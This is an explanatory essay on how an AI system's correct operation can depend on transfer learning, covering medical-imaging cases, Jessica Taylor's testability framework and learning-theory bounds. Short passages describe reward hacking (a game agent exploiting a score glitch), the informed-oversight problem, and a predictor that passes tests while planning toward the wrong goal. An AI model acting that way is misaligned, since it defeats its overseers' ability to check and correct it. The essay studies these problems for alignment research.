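# When a model's correct operation depends on transfer learning

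## What transfer learning is, and two ways to depend on it

Transfer learning is a family of machine-learning techniques in which a model applies what it learned from one task or dataset, the source, to another, the target. Engineers use it mostly where target examples are scarce or expensive. For example, a radiologist has to label X-rays by hand, whereas huge numbers of labelled photographs of dogs and teapots already exist. Large language models, the systems behind today's chat assistants, take the idea furthest, since nearly everything they can do starts from earlier training on general text. Such a system's correct operation can depend on transfer learning in two ways, which call for different evidence.

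### One classifier, from photographs to X-rays

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) describes what was then the standard recipe for transfer learning in medical imaging. An engineer takes a network designed for ImageNet, a collection of roughly one million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The engineer keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) learned from those photographs and continues training the network on medical images. One of the paper's target datasets, CheXpert, consists of chest X-rays in which the network has to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.

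Training on the photographs is called pretraining, which is usually large and general. Training on the X-rays is called fine-tuning, which means training the same weights further on a narrower task. Training on the X-rays alone, starting from random weights, is called training from scratch.

What the photographs can contribute is features. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally and can use for its output, such as an edge or a texture. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole network as

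$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g_B$ turns it into a list of features, $B$ stands for the weights that do this, and $v$, the "head", is a last layer that combines the features into an answer. Pretraining produces a set of feature weights, $B_0$. A linear probe freezes the feature weights at $B_0$ and trains only a new head on the X-rays. Full fine-tuning also starts at $B_0$ but trains the head and feature weights together. It usually gives better accuracy on data like the training data, though Kumar and colleagues found that it can do worse than the probe on data unlike it. They also point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same training error and differ only in their starting point. The photographs can therefore affect a fine-tuned X-ray classifier only through $B_0$.

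Features that a model learns by separating ImageNet classes, such as wombats and academic robes, might be of little use for reading medical images. A photograph usually has one clear subject, while a radiologist looks for small local variations in tissue, such as the white opaque patches that suggest pneumonia.

The X-rays that a hospital takes next year may also differ from the X-rays in the training set. A difference between the inputs or correct answers in training and those in use is a distribution shift. To measure its effect, Kumar and colleagues average the same error $\ell$ over two distributions:

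$$L_{\mathrm{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\mathrm{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$P_{\mathrm{id}}$ is the distribution that supplied the training examples ("in-distribution"), and $P_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is a different one ("out-of-distribution"). The two can differ widely even when their examples look alike to a person. In one reported case, an ImageNet-pretrained network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. It correctly classified 98% of new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 82% of the pictures in a similar set called STL.

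Some shifts are hard to spot because they involve combinations of features. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training samples, which is roughly the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the training patients were between 25 and 60 years old, a 20-year-old patient falls outside. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient may also fall outside if no Hispanic patient in the training set was that old. Physicians have little chance of noticing this when each patient has many measurements, and the paper proposes that models automatically log when they extrapolate.

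### The formal definition

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) gives the definition that most of the field uses. A domain $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$ consists of a feature space, which is the form the inputs take (raw or computed from raw inputs), and a probability distribution over inputs. A task $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f(\cdot)\}$ consists of a set of possible labels and a function that predicts the label of an input, also written $P(y \mid x)$. Given a source domain and task $\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{T}_S$ and a target domain and task $\mathcal{D}_T, \mathcal{T}_T$, transfer learning aims to improve the learning of the target function $f_T$ by using the knowledge in $\mathcal{D}_S$ and $\mathcal{T}_S$, where $\mathcal{D}_S \neq \mathcal{D}_T$ or $\mathcal{T}_S \neq \mathcal{T}_T$. If the domains are the same and the tasks are the same, the problem is ordinary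 machine learning.

Source and target can thus differ in four ways, which Pan and Yang illustrate with document classification. The inputs may take a different form (documents in another language) or follow a different distribution (documents on other topics). The set of labels may differ (ten categories instead of two), or the same input may have different probabilities of receiving each label.

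Under this definition, the X-ray classifier involves two transfers. The first, from photographs to CheXpert, is what Pan and Yang call inductive transfer. It changes the task from recognizing a thousand kinds of object to recognizing five conditions, and the engineer has labelled X-rays to train on. The second, from CheXpert to the patients of a particular hospital, is transductive transfer. It keeps the task but changes the domain, and at first the hospital has no labels for its own images. People who talk about "transfer learning" in medical imaging nearly always mean the first step, but much of the risk to patients comes from the second.

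The definition requires only that transfer aim to improve target learning. Pan and Yang warn that a poorly related source can cause negative transfer, where the model performs worse on the target than it would have without the source. They list "when to transfer" among the field's main questions, along with what to transfer and how, and observe that most work up to then had assumed that source and target were related.

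### From letters on a grid to language models

The earliest experiments showed both the benefit and the harm of transfer. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, objects to histories that start the subject in the 1990s, and recounts work that he published with Ante Fulgosi in 1976 and continued into the 1980s. Their simple network classified letters on a seven-by-five grid. Whenever it made a mistake, the experimenter showed it a letter and the right answer, and counted this as a teaching step. An untrained network needed 12 steps to learn E, F and T, mostly because E and F overlap heavily. A network that had already learned A, B and T needed 3. But a network that had first learned E and F took 8 steps to learn A and B, which an untrained network learned in 2.

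The source in these experiments affected how long training took. Bozinovski also proves that for any two distinct patterns, some teaching sequence leads to correct classification, whatever the network learned before. The experimenter could therefore make up for a bad source with more teaching.

In the early 1990s, Lorien Pratt found a case where transfer reduced accuracy. *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* considers a speech recogniser trained on American speakers that has to serve British ones. The obvious way to adapt it is to copy its weights and continue training. Across seven pairs of tasks, networks trained this way ended up significantly less accurate than networks that started from random weights. Pratt's explanation is that each unit in the first layer draws a boundary through the space of inputs, and training on the source task tends to leave some of these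 boundaries with large weights. The standard training rule changes large weights slowly, so a boundary that is useless for the target task stays where it is. Pratt's algorithm scores each boundary by how well it separates the target data, then shrinks the weights of the poor ones before training begins. This matched the final accuracy of a random start on every task and learned faster on six of the seven.

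In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995), Sebastian Thrun tested how source data affect accuracy when target data are very scarce. His programs had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after a single picture of each. Methods without transfer got about 60% of new pictures right, compared with 50% for guessing. Most methods that also used pictures of five other objects, such as a hammer and a hat, reached about 75%. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. After 20 examples, ordinary neural-network training reached 88.4% and the best transfer method 90.8%.

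In all of this work, a network could learn the target task without transfer, given enough examples. That changed with language models, whose developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, and only then fine-tune it on much smaller collections of instructions, conversations and problems. Nobody expects a network with random weights to learn to hold a conversation from the fine-tuning data alone. The meaning of "source" has also become looser, because the corpus covers thousands of subjects and no one can say exactly which parts of it a given ability comes from.

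### Two ways to depend on the source

In one sense, a system's correct operation depends on transfer learning if the system would perform worse had the source learning never taken place. We can call this causal dependence. It concerns how the system gained an ability, and in principle we can settle whether it holds by training the system again without the source learning and comparing the results.

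In 2019, Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining made surprisingly little difference to the X-ray classifier. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on CheXpert with and without the ImageNet weights, and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With pretraining, the score rose from 88.3% to 88.9% for fluid in the lungs and fell from 85.5% to 84.4% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter). Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Pretraining helped more when target data were scarce. In detecting eye disease from only 5,000 images of the retina, it raised the same network's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%, while two smaller networks gained at most 0.3 points. Causal dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and any claim about it holds only for a particular network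 and amount of target data. We can't draw conclusions about language models from these figures, because a language model's fine-tuning data cover much less of what the model has to do.

The claim can also mean that the people who rely on the system cannot test its behaviour on some inputs, so their grounds for expecting it to behave correctly there are its results on other inputs. We call this evidential dependence. Neither name is standard, and the literature often leaves the distinction implicit, partly because "relying on transfer learning" fits both.

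*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) illustrates the evidential problem with a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The healthy images come from one public dataset and the Covid images from another. The network gets excellent test results, but it has learned to rely on differences between the datasets that have nothing to do with Covid, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. If the test images come from the same two datasets, this shortcut works just as well on them, so the test score can't reveal the fault.

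Philosophers disagree about what is wrong here. Reliabilists think a user may trust a model if it produces a high proportion of correct outputs, and that odd features are a worry only if they lower that proportion. Vandenburgh thinks this standard is too weak. A person who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know the time, because the belief could easily have been false. Vandenburgh argues that a diagnosis based on shoulder space is in much the same position even when it is right. On either view, the hospital does not yet have what it needs to trust the model, because reliabilists also require accuracy where the model is in use and accept that good scores on curated test data may not establish it.

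This hospital can check its model by giving its own patients laboratory tests and comparing the results, but others have no such check. The textbook *Transfer Learning*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, notes that data vary so much with time and situation that developers may never get training data that match the conditions of use. An extreme case comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, Jessica Taylor sorts the parts of an AI system by how far anyone could test their behaviour, and quotes Paul Christiano on a model that judges whether mathematical sentences are true. Its developers can train it only on sentences simple enough for them to evaluate, but would use it on sentences too complex for them to evaluate. Christiano doubts that learning algorithms will generalise reliably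 to a domain where nobody can tell whether they are doing so.

Evidence can also fail to carry over from one model to the next. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, starts from the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. If engineers retrain a component after deployment, they have a new model, and the safety case for the old one may no longer hold.

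Either dependence can occur without the other. A network trained on a few hundred scans to detect a rare disease may get most of its skill from pretraining, but a hospital that has checked it thoroughly on its own patients does not have to take that skill on trust. The Covid detector is the opposite case. Its makers could have trained it from scratch, and their evidence would have been just as weak. Comparing versions with and without pretraining would show whether ImageNet had helped. To find out whether the detector works on its own patients, a hospital needs X-rays of those patients with confirmed diagnoses, whether or not the network was pretrained.

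## When a system relies on behaviour nobody can test

A hospital that doubts its X-ray classifier can check the classifier's answers against laboratory tests. Jessica Taylor's post on transfer learning is about AI systems whose builders can check only some of the system's behaviour this way, or none of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI alignment, listed the post as new in its newsletter of 11 April 2016. The post contains no experiments. Taylor wrote it to separate proposals for aligned AI that rely on transfer from those that don't.

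Taylor considers a component of a larger system, such as a predictor or a solver, that is too complex to write by hand, so engineers have to train it. She asks whether they could easily test the behaviour through which it affects the rest of the system. If they could test all of it, the system does not rely on transfer learning for that component. If some of it is untestable but analogous to behaviour they can test, the system does rely on transfer learning, because its builders are hoping that a component that does well on the tests will also do well elsewhere. Taylor considers it worse still if some of the behaviour is untestable and unlike anything testable, since good test results then give little reason to expect the component to do well there.

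### Behaviour that someone could test on any input

Suppose a system has to answer questions as a particular person would after thinking briefly. Given a question, a predictor outputs a probability for each answer the person might give, and the system draws its answer at random according to those probabilities. The predictor affects the rest of the system only through these probabilities, which engineers can test because the person is available. If two predictors differ significantly, the engineers can ask the person questions and eventually find out which one is better.

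It may take several questions to tell two predictors apart. Suppose one gives "yes" a probability of 90% on each of 20 questions, and the other gives it 50%. If the person says yes to 18 of them, the first predictor gave that set of answers a probability nearly 1,600 times as high as the second did.

Taylor's other example is a SAT solver, a program for the Boolean satisfiability problem. Its input is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as

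$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The solver has to find values that make the whole formula true. Here $x$ true, $y$ false and $z$ true will do. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, so finding a good one can be very hard, but checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the formula. Engineers can score a solver by how many problems it solves.

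Taylor defines "testable" more precisely by imagining ten candidate components. One is good, and the other nine come with no guarantee. The behaviour counts as testable if the engineers can use the ten to produce a component about as good as the good one, using some extra resources.

This is easy with SAT solvers. The engineers run all ten on every problem and keep any assignment that passes the check. The combination solves everything the good solver solves, using ten times the computing. It also helps when a solver reports that it has found no solution. The simple check can't test that report because there is no assignment to check, but another candidate may find one and show that the first stopped too early.

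Predictors are harder, because asking the person every question would make the predictor pointless. Taylor's solution is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a human should label. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes an active learner as keeping a set of plausible hypotheses and requesting labels that will rule some of them out. When all ten predictors roughly agree, their prediction must be close to the good predictor's, so the system can use it. When they disagree, the system asks the person and gives less weight to the predictors that did badly. If the person's answers were fully predictable and the good predictor never erred, each question would eliminate at least one bad predictor, so nine questions would be enough. Real answers are noisier, so the system needs to ask more questions, and learning theory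 gives general bounds on how many.

This procedure only works if the person could answer any question, though they will answer only a few. A bad candidate might differ from the good one on a single question in a million. Random spot checks would almost certainly miss the difference, but comparing the candidates finds it, because they disagree on that question and the person can say which answer is right. If the person couldn't answer that question, the bad candidate might match the good one on every question they can answer, and further tests would not separate the two. Being able to test a behaviour on any input therefore matters more than actually testing it on every input.

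The definition assumes that one of the ten predictors is good. If all ten had the same flaw, they would agree with one another, and the system would never ask the person anything.

Testability also depends on who does the testing. Taylor mentions approval-directed agents, which choose the actions that an overseer would rate most highly. An overseer who doesn't understand an action can't rate it properly, and the agent may have computed things about the action that the overseer doesn't know. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem, which Taylor and colleagues phrase as the question of how to train a system to take actions that help an overseer assess its performance accurately. Taylor thinks all of the agent's behaviour becomes testable if the overseer is smart and well-informed enough. Whether an agent relies on transfer could therefore depend on its overseer.

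### Ten weeks of thought and hard mathematics

Taylor creates a case that does rely on transfer by giving the predictor a second input, a time limit. It now has to predict what the person would answer after thinking for that long.

People tend to give better answers after more thought, so a predictor that produced those answers without the extra thought would be very useful. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Paul Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with the help of a function $J$ that also answers questions. He calls the resulting answers $R[J]$, and regards $R[J]$ as an improved version of $J$ because he can consult $J$ as often as he likes. If $J = R[J]$, further reflection changes nothing, and $J$ reflects his considered judgment.

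In Taylor's example, it costs too much to have someone think for two weeks, so engineers can test the predictor only on shorter periods, but the rest of the system uses its predictions for ten-week periods. The engineers can still use the ten-candidate procedure for periods under two weeks. At ten weeks, the procedure fails as soon as the candidates disagree, because nobody will spend ten weeks thinking to settle which is right.

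Taylor suggested one way a predictor might pass the short tests and fail later. Shallow pattern recognition may be enough to predict a minute of a person's thought, but predicting weeks of it probably requires working out which thoughts are worth having, which is a kind of planning. The predictor could be very good at planning towards a goal but mediocre at inferring the person's goal. Its predictions would then look right in testing but occasionally be plans for the wrong goal. She presented this as a possible problem, not necessarily the most likely one.

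Her second example is an estimator of mathematical facts. Engineers train it to predict numbers they can compute, and the system uses its predictions for numbers that are too hard to compute. The idea comes from Christiano's essay *Learning and logic*, published on Arbital.

Christiano was interested in tasks where success is not a simple function of anything we observe, and he chose logic because it lets us state a goal exactly. His toy problem uses a program $f$ that is short to write down but prohibitively slow to run. Given $x$, the task is to find a $y$ such that $f(x, y) = 1$. If $f$ were fast, this would closely resemble a SAT problem, and we could check any proposed $y$ by running $f$. Because $f$ is too slow, nobody can check whether a proposed $y$ is correct, even though everybody agrees on what would make it correct.

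One response is to treat the problem as ordinary supervised learning. The engineers sample logical sentences, have the model give each a probability of being true, and adjust its weights so that it gives higher probabilities to the correct answers. Christiano doubts this approach in the passage that Taylor quotes, and calls the step from simple sentences to complex ones "a strong form of transfer learning", because the model has had no training on complex sentences.

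He finds generalisation from easy cases to hard ones plausible for a simple function such as multiplication. But estimating whether a sentence is true draws on many different abilities, and he expects the resulting estimator to be complex and messy. He would be "completely unsurprised" if many models that did well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on very hard ones. He also thinks that training on people's best guesses about hard sentences doesn't help, because it produces a model that predicts those guesses.

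The argument relies mainly on the comparison with multiplication, which is an appeal to plausibility. A short rule covers every multiplication, so a learner that has found the rule has no more to learn about large numbers. But a learner can fit small multiplications in other ways, such as by memorising them, so a simple target doesn't guarantee good transfer. Transfer may also work for a complex target if hard sentences require the same skills as easy ones in longer chains. Christiano had little evidence in 2016. By his account, the few researchers who had applied machine learning to such problems restricted themselves to easy sentences, where they could compute the truth or judge a proposed solution.

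He also wrote that he might at some point be convinced that controlling AI inherently rests on assumptions about transfer, with no option but to hope that learned functions generalise as intended. He had not given up on avoiding this, and went on to sketch a scheme that trains a model on the consistency of its own answers. Taylor took a similar position. She strongly preferred approaches that don't rely on transfer, but thought relying on it might prove necessary in practice. The question was still unresolved in 2026, when it came up in an argument about training proxies, the easily supervised tasks that developers use in place of the tasks that matter.

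### Paperclips and human values

In Taylor's worst case, the tests don't resemble the way the system will use the component. Suppose engineers want an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in alignment. The AI builds a model of the world, and the engineers look inside the model for the concept "paperclip", which is the component. They can test it to some extent by using the model to predict what pictures of paperclips look like and comparing the predictions with real pictures. But the system will use the concept to choose plans, including plans to manufacture paperclips with new technology. Even with a great deal of money, it would be extremely hard to test whether such plans produce paperclips.

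A concept that means "things that look like paperclips in photographs" would pass the picture test, but an AI that maximised it might fill warehouses with foil shapes too weak to hold paper. Taylor and colleagues include two related problems in their list of research topics. One is how to build systems that pursue goals defined by the state of the world instead of by their own sensory data. The other is how to train classifiers whose concepts exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases, many of which new manufacturing technology is likely to produce.

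Taylor sees the same difficulty in value learning, where an AI infers what people value from what they do. Engineers can test the model's predictions of behaviour, but a model can predict behaviour well and still get the values wrong. This matters if they then build a system to maximise those values. For example, two models might both predict that a smoker will buy a packet every morning. In one model, the smoker values smoking. In the other, the smoker is addicted and wants to quit. A system that acted on the first model would supply cigarettes, while one that acted on the second would help the smoker quit.

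Taylor writes that if we have to find the right concept without being able to test our guess, perhaps we "aren't totally doomed", but we are worse off than with the alternatives. She would want at least some way to test the component in principle, so that the important behaviour had a testable analogue.

### What makes two behaviours analogous

Taylor illustrates "analogous" with examples but never defines it. This is a gap, because whether a design belongs with the ten-week predictor or the paperclip maximiser depends on the definition.

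Two tasks can look alike to a person without a model's success at one carrying over to the other. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, and researchers discover that it has learned to recognise brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one. It would therefore misidentify a Soviet tank under cloud, although to a person that task is almost the same as recognising one in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues add a similar anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

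A workable definition has to include the learner. Let $T$ be the inputs on which engineers can test, $U$ the inputs on which they can't, and $H$ the set of components that their training might plausibly produce. Write $L_T(h)$ and $L_U(h)$ for the average error of component $h$ on each set of inputs. Then the behaviour on $U$ is analogous to the behaviour on $T$ to the extent that

$$L_T(h) \text{ is small} \;\Rightarrow\; L_U(h) \text{ is small, for every } h \in H$$

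This is a reading of Taylor's idea, not her own formula, but it fits her examples. The ten-week predictions are analogous to the shorter ones if training tends to produce models of how the person thinks, and much less so if it tends to produce collections of their first reactions. It also means that nobody can judge an analogy from the two sets of inputs alone. Changing the training method changes $H$, so an analogy that held for the old method may fail for the new one.

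Engineers can't verify the implication directly, since that would require $L_U$. They have to argue for it from what they know about the learner, and that argument is stronger for the time-limit example than for the paperclip one. The predictor receives the same kind of question with a larger time limit, and the right answer is still what the person would say. In Pan and Yang's terms, the task stays the same and the domain changes. The paperclip concept goes from predicting pictures to choosing plans, which is a new task, and nobody can supply labels for it.

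A learner could also help by detecting that an analogy is in doubt, and Taylor and colleagues discuss several methods. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability distribution over its own parameters, could include a variable for how much light levels matter. It would then be especially uncertain about an American tank in sunshine. An active learner could choose a picture of such a tank and ask a human to label it, and the label would rule out the brightness hypothesis. The Bayesian method works only if the classifier has the right variables, which the paper notes is hard to arrange in practice. Most work on active learning assumes either a very simple class of hypotheses or test examples from a distribution that the learner could already sample in training. Taylor and colleagues consider both assumptions far too strong for general use.

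Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem, because people can't always supply the missing label. A person can tell from a picture which army a tank belongs to, but nobody can label a ten-week prediction or an intractable sentence. The system could at least decline to answer in those cases, so its users would know which answers were unavailable.

### How much a system relies on transfer

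Taylor's cases are less distinct than her descriptions suggest. Her definition of testable allows "some amount of overhead", but she doesn't say how much, so a bigger budget can make a behaviour testable. The two-week limit is also a matter of money, since a developer could pay five people to think for ten weeks and get five real tests of the predictions that matter. Five tests could expose a predictor that usually fails, but they would probably miss one that fails on one question in a thousand.

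Developers can't run an equivalent test, at any budget, for a sentence whose truth is beyond any feasible computation. This difference matters to anyone choosing between designs, though Taylor treats the two examples as the same kind of reliance. Some hard sentences are settled later, when a mathematician finds a proof or a faster computer finishes the calculation, and developers can then score the model's old predictions. But these are likely to be the easier sentences, so a good score on them is weaker evidence about the rest.

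A predictor relies more on transfer the further its use extends beyond the periods on which it was tested. One tested up to two weeks and used for fifteen days relies on transfer far less than one used for ten weeks. Developers could test a similar extrapolation by training a predictor only on periods of up to two days and then testing it at just under two weeks. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, compared with the fivefold increase from two weeks to ten. Success would be good evidence that this kind of learner generalizes to longer periods, but it would not rule out a change that begins only in the third week, such as the person starting to question assumptions they had held until then.

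How much reliance is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Taylor and colleagues have in mind guarantees such as that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. By this standard they find conformal prediction inadequate, because it outputs a set of possible answers that, under certain statistical assumptions, contains the true one about 95% of the time. That rate might be fine for a system that recommends films, but if one wrong answer could be catastrophic, even a modest amount of untested transfer may be too much.

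### Correct answers with unchecked effects

Taylor cautions that in her SAT example, checking that a solution satisfies the formula may not be enough if the system uses the solution for anything beyond learning that one exists. Some correct solutions might cause the rest of the system to behave badly.

Suppose a hospital uses a solver to draw up its nurses' rota. The formula requires two nurses on every shift and forbids anyone from working a day shift straight after a night shift. The solver returns a rota that satisfies every condition but gives one nurse all the weekend nights. The rota passes the check because nobody thought to put fairness into the formula. The solver's choice among valid rotas is behaviour that affects the hospital and that nobody has tested. If 1,024 rotas satisfy the conditions, that choice carries up to 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1024 = 10$) that the check doesn't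 constrain.

The hospital could add a fairness condition, which would leave the solver fewer valid rotas to choose from. If the hospital only needed to know whether its present staff could cover all the shifts, it could ignore the rota's details, and the check would cover everything it used. But if it uses those details, it still relies on the solver to choose well among the remaining valid rotas, perhaps because its past choices were good. The hospital is then relying on transfer again, even though the solver looked fully testable.

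A stronger component can make this worse. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to play video games with its score as the reward. If it finds a glitch that produces enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game the programmers cared about. The score is easy to test, but a more capable learner is better at finding ways to raise it without playing well.

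Using a component can also change the inputs it receives. In the same paper's extension of the tank story, the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Earlier tests would no longer describe the classifier's performance, even if they had covered every kind of tank picture that existed at the time.

### Where the two kinds of dependence come apart

Taylor's criterion concerns evidential dependence, not causal dependence. Every learned component depends causally on its training, so pretraining is the source in the table for the causal question. Each cell contains an imagined system.

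| | Would perform worse without pretraining | Would perform as well without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could test all the behaviour that matters** | A pretrained SAT solver; the system checks every solution and uses only the fact that one exists | A predictor of one person's quick answers, trained from scratch on many of them; the person can answer any question |
| **Some of the behaviour that matters is untestable** | A pretrained language model, fine-tuned on easy mathematical sentences and used on sentences too hard for anyone to evaluate | A predictor trained from scratch on reflection of under two weeks and used for ten weeks |

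Nearly all of the pretrained solver's skill may come from pretraining. If that skill doesn't carry over to a new kind of formula, the solver finds fewer solutions, and the check rejects any wrong ones. This failure is visible, though it can still cause problems for a system that needs an answer by a deadline. When the language model's skill doesn't carry over, it still produces probabilities for hard sentences, and its users can't tell which ones are bad.

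As with the Covid detector, training the ten-week predictor from scratch does not strengthen the evidence for its answers. The solver stays in the top row only while the system uses only the fact that a solution exists. Once the hospital posts the solver's rotas on the wall, it also matters which valid rota the solver chooses, and the check does not cover that choice.

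## What tests on one set of inputs guarantee about another

Engineers can't test a component on every input it will receive, so they test it on a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, has several results about when that conclusion follows. We can apply three of them to Taylor's ten candidate predictors. These three results make different assumptions about future inputs, but none of them justifies concluding that ten-week predictions are good from tests on predictions of under two weeks.

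### A random sample of questions

Suppose each of the ten predictors answers yes or no, and the engineers put a random sample of 1,000 questions to the person. Let $\hat L(h)$ be the share of these questions that predictor $h$ gets wrong, and $L(h)$ the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution that the questions came from. For a single predictor and $n$ questions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than $t$:

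$$P\big(|\hat L(h)-L(h)|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

But the engineers want to pick the predictor with the best score, and ten predictors have ten chances of getting a good score by luck. They therefore need a guarantee that holds for all $k$ predictors at once, which is why the result goes by the name of uniform convergence. Adding up the $k$ chances and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

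With 10 predictors, 1,000 questions and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), $t$ is about 0.055. A predictor that got 4% of the sample wrong will get at most 9.5% of new questions wrong.

The number of candidates has little effect on the gap because it appears inside a logarithm. With a million candidates instead of ten, the gap only rises to 0.094. Engineers training a neural network choose among infinitely many settings of its weights, so the theory uses a measure of the candidates' flexibility instead of their number, such as the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Ten candidates have a VC dimension of at most 3, because labelling four inputs in every possible way takes at least 16 candidates.

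All of this assumes that the new questions come from the same distribution as the sample. If the 1,000 questions all had time limits under two weeks, $L(h)$ is the error rate on questions with limits that short. Asking a million more of them would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but would give no information about questions with ten-week limits. The Covid detector's test score had the same limitation.

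The guarantee also covers only an average. A predictor with an error rate of 1% could make all of its errors on medical questions.

### A running count of mistakes

In online learning, questions arrive one at a time. The learner predicts an answer, sees the correct one, and adjusts before the next question. The theory's guarantees require no assumption about where the questions come from, so they hold even if an opponent picks the questions to cause as many mistakes as possible.

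If one of the ten predictors is perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most 3 mistakes, however many questions it answers. The algorithm keeps every predictor that has made no mistakes so far and gives the majority's answer. Each time that answer is wrong, it drops at least half of the remaining predictors. At most five of the ten remain after one mistake, two after two mistakes and one after three. That last predictor must be the perfect one, so the algorithm makes no more mistakes. For $N$ predictors, the limit is $\log_2 N$, rounded down.

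If no candidate is perfect, the mistakes may never stop. But for some classes of candidates, there are algorithms that make at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ more mistakes over $T$ questions than the best candidate, so the number of extra mistakes per question shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

These results limit the number of mistakes but not their timing. The ten predictors might agree on every question for a year, so that the algorithm makes no mistakes and eliminates none of them. Then a question splits them, and the majority is wrong. If that answer decides whether to start a dangerous experiment, this one mistake could cause serious harm, even though at most two more can follow.

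The learner also has to find out the true answer after each prediction. Without the answers to ten-week questions, the algorithm could make the same mistake on every one, and the limit of 3 would not apply.

### Questions that separate the candidates

Active learning avoids harmful surprises by looking for disagreements among candidate predictors before they matter. In the best case, the learner finds a question on which half of the candidates predict yes and half predict no, so the person's answer eliminates half of them. If the learner can keep finding such questions, it needs at most 4 to identify a perfect predictor among ten candidates, and about 20 to identify one among a million.

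Taylor's procedure could need as many as nine questions for ten predictors, because disagreements don't always split the candidates evenly. The worst case is easy to construct. Take a correct rule $h$ and, for each input $a$, a rival that differs from it only at $a$:

$$h_a(x)=\begin{cases}1-h(x) & \text{if } x=a\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Asking about $a$ eliminates only one rival, $h_a$. Eliminating a million rivals therefore takes a million questions, and a learner that stops after a thousand still has 999,000 left. Active learning has no advantage here because the person has to label every input on which any rival differs.

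These rivals are also hard to exclude in advance. If the candidates are all possible computer programs, for instance, adding one "if" statement can turn a correct program into a rival. Engineers could reasonably assume that $h$ is more likely than its rivals because it is simpler. But that is a judgement about which rules to expect, and they would be relying on it for every input they hadn't tested.

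### When the inputs change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier trained on one distribution could do on another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to serve a new user. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for a rule's error rate on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error rate on the target. Leaving aside sampling error, their bound is

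$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)+\lambda$$

The source error is what an ordinary test measures. The divergence, $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, compares how often two rules disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target, and takes the pair from the class $\mathcal H$ for which the difference is largest:

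$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal D_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{\mathcal D_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

Finally, $\lambda$ is the combined error of the rule $h^*$ that does best on both domains together:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The bound holds because, on the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus $\lambda$, the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on both domains.

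Take two predictors, A and B, that give the same answer to every question with a time limit under two weeks but disagree on 30% of ten-week questions. If they are the whole class, half the divergence is 0.3. Suppose A predicts all of Anna's answers correctly. Both predictors then have a source error of 0, and $\lambda$ is 0 because A is perfect on both domains, so the bound is 30% for both. B's error rate on ten-week questions is 30% and A's is 0, but the bound can't distinguish them because their test scores are identical.

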